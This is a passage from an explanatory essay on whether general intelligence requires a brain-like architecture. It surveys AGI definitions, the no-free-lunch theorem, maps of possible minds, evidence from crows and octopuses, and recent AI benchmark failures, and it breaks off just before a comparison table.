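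They say explicitly that they judge what a system can do, not how it does it, and cite Marr for the distinction. Their treatment of memory shows how they differ from Hendrycks and colleagues. They ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time, because short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain that may not matter for a machine. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this causes a problem, since a system that looks up a historical date has shown that it can search, not that it can remember. At a minimum, they would give the human participants the same tools.

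Burnell and colleagues also expect machines to have abilities that people lack. Some machines already perceive through lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and language models take in text without seeing or touching it. The researchers say an AGI should understand a passage of text at least as well as a person who reads it.

The human baseline is more demanding than it looks. A system that beats the median person on all ten faculties matches, in their words, "at least 50% of the human sample". But if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fail. The test can still be useful, since employers and governments may well want to know when a machine has no weak spots. But a machine could fail it and still be as general as most of the people in the sample.

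Under this framework the necessity claim is an empirical prediction that no machine unlike a brain will ever produce a profile without serious gaps.

### LeCun against Hassabis

Both yardsticks assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, disputed this on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although humans are highly specialised and their generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, at which he said "we suck" because people lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. He had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for the same reason in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

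Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

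LeCun developed his side with three colleagues in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their argument comes down to this:

1. Humans are specialised. They are good at the kinds of task that mattered for their survival, and they adapt well only within that range.
2. No learner is best at every problem, so any system with limited resources has to specialise.
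3. A standard that covers only some tasks is not general.
4. Human-level intelligence is therefore not general, and no machine that anyone could build would be truly general either.

Goldfeder and colleagues support the first premise with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player ever. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a modern programmer can fairly easily write a program that plays far better. They also mention echolocation, which some animals do better than people.

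Carlsen's losing to a computer is weak evidence for this premise. It shows that humans reach a low level at chess, but the premise is about the range of things they can learn. Chess had no part in human evolution, yet a child can learn it in an afternoon, so the example favours Hassabis on range.

The third premise depends on a strict sense of "general" that people rarely use; a general store, for example, does not sell everything. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this is only semantics. They reply that the wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because developers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating them. They are right about that risk, since a target made only of human abilities leaves out useful things that no person can do.

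### The no-free-lunch theorem

The second premise relies on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. For any two such methods *a* and *b*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*), summed over all possible problems *f*

A problem *f* assigns a score to every candidate, *m* is the number of different candidates tried so far, and *d* is the list of scores found. The equation means that, across all possible problems, methods *a* and *b* are equally likely to find any given list of scores. If *a* does better than *b* on some problems, *b* does better on others by the same total amount.

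Prediction works the same way. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. The Repeater always predicts the digit it has just seen, and the Switcher always predicts the other one. Of the eight possible strings, the Repeater is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the Switcher is right about 001, 010, 101 and 110. Both score four out of eight, and so would any other rule.

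Now suppose that this small world changes slowly, so that no string switches digits more than once. That rules out 010 and 101. The Repeater is right about four of the six remaining strings, while the Switcher is right about only two. Once the world has some structure, one learner can be better than another overall.

The theorem has little bearing on real problems, because it counts every possible problem equally and almost all possible problems have no pattern. For example, a task that requires a yes or no for each of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible answer keys, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs shorter than 1,000 bits. So fewer than one key in 16 million has a description that saves more than 24 bits over listing the answers. The rest are close to random, and nobody can learn them except by memorising them. The problems that people and machines face do have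 patterns. Objects persist, nearby places tend to have similar weather, and the same grammar turns up in millions of sentences.

Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a learner does well by making assumptions that fit its problems. They also argue that, because resources are limited, a system that spends all its capacity on one task will usually beat a system that divides it among many. Their example is AlphaFold, a program DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them.

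This argument is much better than the one from the theorem, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still the more general athlete. Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that tasks with a common structure can help one another, and that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the same network. A single system can therefore be general because it contains specialists. They count this in favour of specialisation, but someone asking whether AGI is possible could equally see it as a way to build one.

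### General, universal and adaptable

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. Legg and Hutter use "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they don't find obvious, a person with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

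Neither side's standard is much use for deciding whether a machine is an AGI. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because an old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program. Intelligence has more to do with finding the right program by learning than with being able to run it. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, makes the related point that a universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually far more slowly, and that the intelligence may be in the program it runs. The standard set by Goldfeder and colleagues is too hard to meet, because most problems outside the sliver they describe are patternless, and no physical system could learn them. An intermediate and more useful question is how wide a range of structured problems a system can learn in a reasonable time.

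Their own replacement for AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is close to that. It is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They are right to value a system's ability to learn over the abilities it already has, but their proposal has some of the same problems they find in AGI. They don't define "useful", and a tester would still have to choose which skills to time and how to weight them. A single system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would also be an AGI by nearly anyone's definition.

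If LeCun is right that no system can be generally intelligent, the necessity claim is true only vacuously. Its defenders would have to restate it in terms of adaptability, and Goldfeder and colleagues offer little support for that version. They infer from the brain's being "a system of systems" that adaptation needs a variety of models arranged in a hierarchy, but they refuse to prescribe an architecture. Hassabis's position directly contradicts the necessity claim, because he attributes the same kind of generality to brains and to existing AI models.

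### The claim that AGI is already here

Early in 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. According to Daily Nous, which quotes them at length, they informally define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. They argue that nobody looks inside another person's head before calling that person intelligent, so people should judge machines by their behaviour too. They also say that large language models now behave in ways comparable to human experts.

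In much of their article, Chen and colleagues answer objections. Some people say that language models have no goals, and Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Others say that intelligence needs a body, and they reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it had no body and communicated by radio. Others point out that language models need far more examples than a child does, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

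The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues cannot dismiss a requirement for motor control as bias towards humans, because their own definition of AGI has that bias. They define AGI by what humans can do, and some of what humans do involves controlling a body. They could avoid this problem by limiting "cognitive tasks" to mental ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but they would have to defend the limit. Will Conner objected that a general intelligence may need to form new goals in new situations, and that the comparison with the Oracle assumes the opposite without argument.

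The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. A big enough table of ready-made answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argued that people infer that others are intelligent because they have reason to think that others produce their answers in a similar way to themselves, and that knowing engineers built a system to produce such answers weakens this inference. This is the only argument in the dispute that bears on mechanism, but it supports the claim that a general intelligence must be built like a brain less than it may seem to. Maudlin would find the inference more plausible for a silicon alien than for the engineered system, so he does not require human biology. Ruling out the table requires only that a system work out its answers somehow, and many systems that are nothing like a brain do that.

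Other people disagree about whether AGI has arrived because they use different definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition, and lists Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, among those who have suggested that some current models already have a kind of AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester says that a model called Astra now meets a definition Forrester published 13 months earlier. Todd judged that the models of early 2026 met none of four prominent definitions. These included the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and OpenAI's, which requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The necessity claim is still open if Todd is right, but already false if Chen and colleagues are, since language models contain no living material and lack the brain's architecture.

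### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the debate over when machines will reach the human level rests on a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight them. The human level is also a shifting standard, because people stopped treating chess as a sign of great intelligence once computers mastered it. They add that it is hard to justify using humans rather than apes as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too.

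Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to errors that few humans would make. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Humans fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so such errors don't prove, as critics claim, that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution against treating success on any single test as proof of general intelligence.

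They are right that no set of weights is uniquely correct, but this rules out fewer comparisons than they suggest. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, it ranks higher under any weights. A machine that did at least as well as a well-educated adult in every domain that Hendrycks and colleagues list would score at least as high overall, whatever the weights. The weights affect which ranks higher only when each does better than the other in some domains, as GPT-5 and a person did.

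Strange intelligence counts against the necessity claim because it allows a system to be general without resembling humans either inwardly or outwardly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. If they are right, the necessity claim becomes more plausible the more exactly a definition of generality requires the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses, because that pattern will be harder for anything unlike a brain to match. Building a machine that makes human mistakes and finds the same things easy may require copying a good deal of the brain, but the ability to solve or learn a very wide range of problems is a much less demanding requirement.

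## Which kinds of minds exist and which could exist

A machine that was general without resembling humans would belong to a large family of minds, which the British philosopher Aaron Sloman named "the space of possible minds" in 1984. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) explains that this space contains the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build. The necessity claim is that every general intelligence lies in the part of this space that meets some biological constraint.

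Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, reports that Sloman expected many discontinuities between things with minds and things without, rather than one sharp line or a smooth scale. Sloman hoped that researchers would compare systems instead of arguing about where minds begin.

### Whether the space has a size

Yampolskiy makes the space of minds more precise by treating every mind as a computer program that would show intelligence if run in a real or simulated body. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, which is also a whole number, so anyone counting upwards would eventually reach every mind. The set of minds is therefore countable. It is also infinite, because anyone could copy a mind whose favourite number is *N*, change that number to *N* + 1 to get a new mind, and repeat the process without end.

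The proof that there are infinitely many minds works, but it would work just as well if the minds differed only in their favourite number, so it doesn't show how many *kinds* of mind there are. Sorting minds from other programs is also a problem. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for telling, from a program alone, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property, and being a mind is presumably such a property. Yampolskiy suggests a time limit on the check, which would make the sorting possible but could leave out slow minds.

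Yampolskiy says that anyone who accepts materialism must accept that software could accurately simulate human minds. This assumes that whatever a brain does is a calculation. Some people who argue that an artificial general intelligence must be built like a brain reject that assumption.

In an infinite list of possible minds, the proportion of any one kind depends on how the minds are ordered or weighted. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, for example, but if the same numbers are written in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, two out of every three are odd. Eliezer Yudkowsky's map, which Yampolskiy reproduces, shows all humans as a tiny circle within the slightly larger circle of biological life, surrounded by a huge expanse of other minds. *Artificial Fun* (2016) concludes that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. Both claims therefore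 depend on a choice of order or weights. Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour short programs, are one option, but other weights would give other answers.

Human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds only in the sense that any finite collection is a tiny part of an infinite one. We can't infer from this how likely an engineer is to find a general intelligence that is unlike a brain.

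There is also no agreed set of dimensions for comparing minds. Sloman's list of contrasts includes serial versus parallel processing, fixed versus reprogrammable behaviour, and whether a system can model other minds. The Czech researcher Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagined a separate axis for every conceivable ability. In *The Book of Minds*, Ball accepts that there is a space of minds but thinks its coordinates are still unknown.

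In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) plots minds on only two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. The corner for beings that are highly conscious but very unlike humans is empty, and he calls it the "void of inscrutability". He argues that if an entity's behaviour were so strange that nobody could make sense of it, the word "conscious" would not apply to it, so he would put it near the brick, at the bottom of both scales. Because a rule for using a word keeps this corner empty, no search for minds could fill it. Shanahan says the diagram's purpose is "purely rhetorical", and in an earlier paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he calls plotting minds this way foolish.

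### Three maps of cognition

In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with a few numbers, such as how fast the coil widens, and found that real shells occupy only a small part of the possible range. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to minds. It defines cognition as the capacity to sense, process and act on information, and treats it as a matter of degree, so that a bacterium has some. The paper draws three maps, called cognition spaces, which place natural, artificial and hybrid systems along a few dimensions and show which regions are empty.

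| Map | Axes | Some systems on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition without neurons | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime mould, organoids (lab-grown miniature organs), xenobots (moving clusters of frog cells) |
| Neural cognition | Agency, interaction between individuals, computational complexity | Ant colonies, humans, robot swarms |
| Human–AI pairs | Complexity of the AI, human control over the exchange, depth of the exchange | A person with a Roomba, with the early chatbot ELIZA, or with a large language model |

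The map of neural cognition matters most for AGI. Living things range along its agency axis from minimal organisms to humans. Ants are simple individuals that interact intensely, and a honeybee colony is further along the axis because each bee also learns and remembers for itself. Artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low, with a large gap between them and the animals that compute as much.

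Solé and colleagues position systems only roughly, relative to one another. Their scales have no units, so the width of a gap on the map depends on how far each axis is stretched. Their choice of axes is also unsettled. For human–AI pairs, one axis is human control over the exchange in the paper's text but human cognitive complexity in the diagram's caption.

### Agency as a stake in one's own survival

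Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with the environment so that it continues to exist as an organised thing. They express this as

*J*(π) = E [ ∫ *V*(*x*(*t*), *E*(*t*)) d*t* ], from time 0 to *T*

𝒜 = | ∂*J* / ∂π |

- *V* is viability, the distance between the system and an irreversible end such as starvation or structural collapse. It depends on the state *x* of the system and the state *E* of its environment.
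- π is the system's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.
- *J*(π) is the total viability that the system can expect up to time *T* if it follows that policy. The E outside the integral means the average over everything that might happen.
- 𝒜 is agency, the amount by which *J* changes when the policy changes slightly.

Suppose a lizard on a hot afternoon moves into the shade with probability *p*. If its expected viability is 10 in the shade and 2 in the sun, its overall expected viability is *J* = 2 + 8*p*, and its agency is 8. A chess program that plays an aggressive opening with probability *p* has zero agency, because the computer stays powered on no matter which opening the program plays, so *J* is the same for every *p*.

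This is why Solé and colleagues put AI systems so low. An organism has to keep working to survive, whereas an operator can copy, pause, reset or restart a program without any loss to it. People also set the program's objectives, and its failures rarely do it lasting harm.

Taken literally, though, the formula can assign an animal less agency the better it looks after itself. Suppose the lizard needs both warmth and shade, so that *J* = 10 − 16(*p* − ½)². A lizard that divides its time perfectly, with *p* = ½, has zero agency, because a slight change at the top of the curve makes no difference. A lizard that divides its time less well, with *p* = ¼, has an agency of 8. Comparing the best available policy with the worst would avoid this, giving both lizards a score of 4. It would also be closer to what Solé and colleagues say they want to measure, which is how much a system's choices matter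 for its survival.

Even the repaired measure depends heavily on circumstances. A zoo lizard whose keeper controls the heating and brings the food has less at stake in its choices than a wild lizard with an identical brain. A language model that had to earn the rent on its own server would have more at stake than the same model does now, even with the same weights. Solé and colleagues, whose idea of agency includes self-repair and regulation of the body's chemistry, could reply that the zoo lizard's body still does both, while no language model repairs its own chips. That difference between organisms and machines is real, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. In the middle of the twentieth century, William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that steered by light and returned to a charging station when low on power. They had more of a stake in their own behaviour than a chess program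 does, but hardly any intelligence.

AI's low position on the map is therefore a fair description of how people keep and use these systems. It would count against their general intelligence only if intelligence required self-maintenance, which the map does not show.

### Impossible, unreachable or unvisited

Solé and colleagues describe the gaps in the map of cognition without neurons as forms that neither evolution nor engineers have produced yet. In their conclusion, they call the gaps in all three maps "reflections of deep constraints and trade-offs". Each explanation could be right for some gaps, but we can't tell from the maps which one applies to a given gap.

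A region of the space of possible minds may be empty because no mind could occupy it. For example, the top of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale belongs to AIXI, which no computer could run. Other designs may be possible but beyond the reach of evolution, which gets to a new design only through ancestors that all survived and reproduced. That may be why no animal moves on wheels. Engineers don't face this limit, since their intermediate stages don't have to work. Other regions have just not been explored yet. Solé and colleagues note that the part of their human–AI map with complex machines and rich conversation was largely empty until large language models arrived.

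The crowded corner of the neural map is a better example, because no organism occupies it. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) presents an earlier version of this map, with "autonomy" in place of agency, and explains why living things stay at the autonomous end. A complex organism needs computation to predict its surroundings, but natural selection keeps extra computation only if it helps the organism preserve itself. An animal that played superb chess but never looked for food would starve. Evolution therefore could not produce systems with high computation and little autonomy, but engineers built them within decades, because a computer does not have to feed itself. The absence of such systems in nature did not prove that they were impossible.

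Raup could investigate the gaps in his map of shells because its axes were the parameters of a procedure for drawing them. He could draw the shell that belonged at any empty point and ask what was wrong with it. Solé and colleagues can't do the same with minds, because nobody has a procedure that turns "high agency, high computation, little social interaction" into a particular mind. Until someone does, an empty region on a cognition map is mostly a suggestion about what to try to build.

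### The roads that brains and computers did not take

Solé and Seoane describe two extreme answers to the question of whether evolution would produce similar minds if it started again. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held that evolution is contingent, meaning that small accidents change its course, so a second run would lead to a different living world. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a similar view of AI, and expects engineers to create "artificial aliens" that can think what humans can't. The opposite answer draws on convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same solution. For example, the camera eye, which has a lens that focuses light on a sensitive surface, evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in some jellyfish.

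Solé and Seoane think convergence is common in cognition, and some of their examples include machines. One concerns wiring. Rent's rule, which engineers use for computer chips, says

*C* = *kN*^*p*

where *C* is the number of connections between a block of *N* components and everything outside it, *k* is the average number of connections per component, and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. If *p* were 0.75, a block sixteen times as large would need only eight times as many outside connections. The nervous system of a tiny roundworm and the human cortex both have values of *p* close to the most efficient one for a system built from modules within modules, and large chips follow the same kind of rule. Long connections cost space and energy in any material, so this looks like a constraint that applies to any physical mind. It is also a very loose one, since a chip can obey it while running almost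 any program.

Another example is the threshold unit, which adds up its inputs and responds when the total is high enough. Neurons and the networks of genes that control a cell both do roughly this. Artificial neurons do too, but they are weaker evidence of convergence because engineers copied the idea from biology.

Brains and computers have also developed differently. Early computers used vacuum tubes that often failed, so John von Neumann worked on how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, like the brain, which keeps working when neurons die. Reliable integrated circuits made the problem less pressing, and computer designers largely dropped it. Brains never evolved a way to copy everything they have learned into another brain. Solé and Seoane believe that AI has also developed without the more important influences of a body, natural selection and cooperation with others. They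 expect real autonomy only in minds shaped by these influences, and suspect that the range of alien minds is "deeply limited".

One argument that only certain kinds of minds are possible draws on the work of the biologist Pere Alberch, who studied deformed embryos. He found that their deformities fall into orderly types. Natural selection can't explain this order, because it has no chance to shape an embryo that dies. The order arises because the process of development allows only certain mistakes. The analogy is ingenious but doesn't carry over easily to AI. The deformed embryos all grew by the same process as their healthy siblings, but a language model doesn't develop from an embryo, so the limits of that process don't apply to it.

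Solé and Seoane's forecasts are another reason for caution. In May 2022 they wrote that computers' language abilities were "very far from true language abilities", and suggested that evolution might be an easier route to human-like language than design. ChatGPT was released that November. By 2026 Solé and his new co-authors described language models as capable of sustained, abstract and flexible interaction with people. The models had acquired this ability without bodies or natural selection.

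### One capacity, several mechanisms

Multiple realizability is the thesis that physically different mechanisms can produce the same mental capacity. Hilary Putnam introduced it in the 1960s as an argument against the theory that each mental state is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that theory were true of hunger, every hungry creature would have to be capable of the same brain state, including an octopus, despite its very different brain. Putnam thought this very unlikely, and a single mental state that a mammal and an octopus shared, but that had a different physical basis in each, would refute the theory. He proposed instead that hunger is a functional state, defined by what causes it and what it leads a creature to do.

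Jerry Fodor generalised the argument in 1974. Economists have laws about money, but money can be coins, shells or entries in a ledger, and no physical description fits all forms of money and nothing else. Fodor thought psychology might be like economics, with useful laws of its own about states that share no physical make-up.

Putnam and Fodor mostly argued from what is conceivable, but experiments can test the thesis on a small scale. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe tadpoles whose eyes experimenters had moved to the tail. The optic nerves connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. Visual learning evidently doesn't require one fixed pathway from eye to brain. In another experiment, which Solé and colleagues describe, José Halloy's team put small robots among living insects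 and gave the robots the chemical signals and patterns of movement that the insects respond to. The mixed group reached collective decisions in the same way as insects alone. The system kept this modest ability even though electronics had replaced part of its living material.

The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that real cases of multiple realization are rarer than Putnam's followers assume. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) they argue that a physical difference between two things counts only if it makes them do the same job in different ways. Shapiro's example is the corkscrew. A corkscrew with two levers and a waiter's corkscrew with one remove a cork in different ways, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design do not, because the metal makes no difference to the method. Pezzulo and Levin give a biological case that seems to pass this test.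 A newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells arranged in a ring, but when experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent round on itself, forming the same tube in a different way.

Polger and Shapiro's condition requires any argument from animals to show a difference in how two brains produce the same ability. Showing that a crow's brain looks different from a monkey's is not enough.

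### Crows and the missing neocortex

In humans and other mammals, the neocortex is the largest part of the pallium, the upper region of the forebrain. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes its six layers, in which the deeper neurons mostly send signals out of the cortex while those nearer the surface connect to other parts of it. Birds have a pallium without this layered sheet, and most of it consists of nuclei, which are clusters of connected neurons. Solé and Seoane estimate that the bird and mammal lineages separated about 340 million years ago.

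Birds lack a neocortex, yet experiments show that they do not run mainly on instinct, as biologists once thought. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs to pull insects from holes. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide both worms, which they prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. Four hours later the birds searched for the worms, but after 124 hours those that had learned that worms rot went for the peanuts. They remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens would pick out a tool and keep it for a task they would not face until the next day. Critics replied that the ravens might only have learned to value an object associated with food, which would require no thought about the future, but even that would be quite flexible learning without a neocortex.

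In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted more than a billion neurons in the pallium of a raven, about as many as in the cortex of a capuchin monkey, which has a much heavier brain. Bird neurons are smaller and more tightly packed. The intelligence of birds is therefore strong evidence against the claim that intelligence needs a layered neocortex, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it needs a great many neurons.

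Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 examined how the brains of birds and mammals evolved. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked the formation of neurons in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits that process sensory information follow a similar plan in the adults, but their neurons form at different times and in different parts of the embryo's brain, so the researchers concluded that birds and mammals evolved these circuits separately. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types and found that birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons, with mammals and reptiles, but that many of their excitatory neurons, which activate others, have diverged. Nikolai Hecker, Stein Aerts and colleagues compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and found that neurons in one region of the bird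 pallium most resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

Birds and mammals built comparable circuits partly from inherited cells and partly from new ones. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes a visual pathway in birds in which one region processes colour and orientation and passes the results to another, which recognises objects and learns categories. The mammalian visual cortex also works in stages, from simple features to whole objects. Birds and mammals also have similar loops from the pallium through the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain. These loops help birds learn songs and mammals learn movements.

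These similarities can support opposite conclusions. Someone who doubts the necessity claim can argue that evolution found two routes to flexible intelligence, only one of which involves a neocortex. A defender can reply that both routes led to the same circuits, which suggests that nothing else works. Polger and Shapiro's standard gives the defender some support, since layers and clusters that carry out the same steps may be no more different than steel and aluminium corkscrews.

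The defender's inference is too strong, because the similarities between bird and mammal brains may come from what both lineages inherited. They began with the same kinds of neuron and much of the same genetic machinery. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* finds the same pattern in turtles and geckos, whose brains differ mainly because each lineage adjusted programs it had inherited. The bird evidence makes it plausible that vertebrate neurons work well in only a few arrangements, but it cannot show that chips have to use the same ones.

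### The octopus

Octopuses are a more distant comparison. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and around two thirds of them are in its arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord electrically. The arm reached out almost as an intact one would. The brain apparently doesn't have to plan the details of the movement, because the arm's own neurons can control them.

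An octopus's brain still has some control over its arms. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to guide a single arm through a clear maze to food that they could see but the arm could not smell or taste, so information from the eyes must have helped direct the arm. Octopuses can also open jars, and some carry coconut shells to use later as shelter.

The octopus nervous system departs further from the human plan than a crow's brain does. It probably also uses a different method to control movement, since octopus arms work out their own movements instead of leaving that to the brain, as human arms do. This counts against requiring a general intelligence to control everything from one centre. But the octopus brain also shares some features with other brains. In the vertical lobe, a region for learning, signals fan out to millions of tiny neurons and then converge on far fewer,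 much as they do in the part of the insect brain that learns smells. Connections in the vertical lobe also grow stronger with use, like those in the mammalian hippocampus.

### What animals cannot settle

Mammals, birds and octopuses all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one test of whether intelligence needs neurons than to three independent tests. Animals can show that a feature is unnecessary when a capable species lacks it, as crows lack a neocortex. But they can't show whether neurons are necessary, because no animal with comparable abilities lacks them.

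Organisms that have no neurons at all might seem to fill the gap. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell, can find a short path through a maze. Its body is a network of tubes, and Solé and colleagues describe its behaviour as minimising the cost of moving fluid through them, which for each tube is

½ · (*L* / *D*) · *Q*²

where *L* is the tube's length, *D* is how easily fluid passes through it, and *Q* is the flow. Suppose two tubes join the same pieces of food, one twice as long as the other and otherwise alike. Of every 3 units of flow, the cheapest division sends 2 through the short tube and 1 through the long one. Tubes that carry more flow grow wider, which draws still more flow to them, so the short route wins. No part of the mould represents the maze or compares the routes. Solé and colleagues give part of the credit to the experimenter, whose walls limit where the mould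 can grow.

Organisms without neurons can solve problems, but their intelligence is far from general. Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and they compare organisms by the size of the largest goal they can pursue. A bacterium follows the local concentration of sugar, while a person can work to stabilise world food prices in the next century. In their account, simple organisms have mostly short-sighted goals and a limited range of solutions. No known organism without neurons comes close to a crow in generality, and crows fall far short of a definition of AGI based on what humans can do. Humans are the only species that meets that standard, so there is no second example among animals to compare them with.

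Every animal has living cells, a body and a need to keep itself alive. These features always occur together in nature, so comparing species can't show which of them general intelligence depends on, if any. A language model running in a data centre has none of them, so its successes and failures are better evidence on this point than any animal's.

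## How today's strongest AI systems compare with brains

By late 2026 language models could do research mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model, and guided the work until Claude got ahead of him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents from OpenAI had taken 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

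Today's strongest AI systems show that at least one very demanding kind of reasoning doesn't need living tissue. Whether they count as AGI depends on the definition, and they still do badly at some things that people find easy.

### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

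Some of that fall is to be expected, since a model that answers 97% of questions correctly, with errors at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. But people expect perfect consistency on questions this easy. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose failures. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore good evidence of where failures cluster, but it doesn't show how often users would encounter them.

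The gap is much wider on a test of what people infer from a glance. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people averaged 93.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, but only 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so most of its right answers depended on them. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to misreading what was visible, 41% to missing what the scene implied and only 5% to faulty logic.

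The human score partly reflects the test's design, because reviewers kept only the questions on which they all agreed, 522 of the original 3,466. But this can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points. On text-based tests, the gap has almost disappeared. Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, and its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

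OpenAI's scores on the glance test rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.6% with GPT-6 Astra, so it would be rash to treat the visual failures as a fixed limit. They could still be due to the lack of a visual system like ours, as someone who thinks general intelligence needs a brain's architecture might argue.

### A transformer beside a brain

The table compares a large transformer with a human brain. The last column separates likenesses that engineers designed from those that appeared in training.

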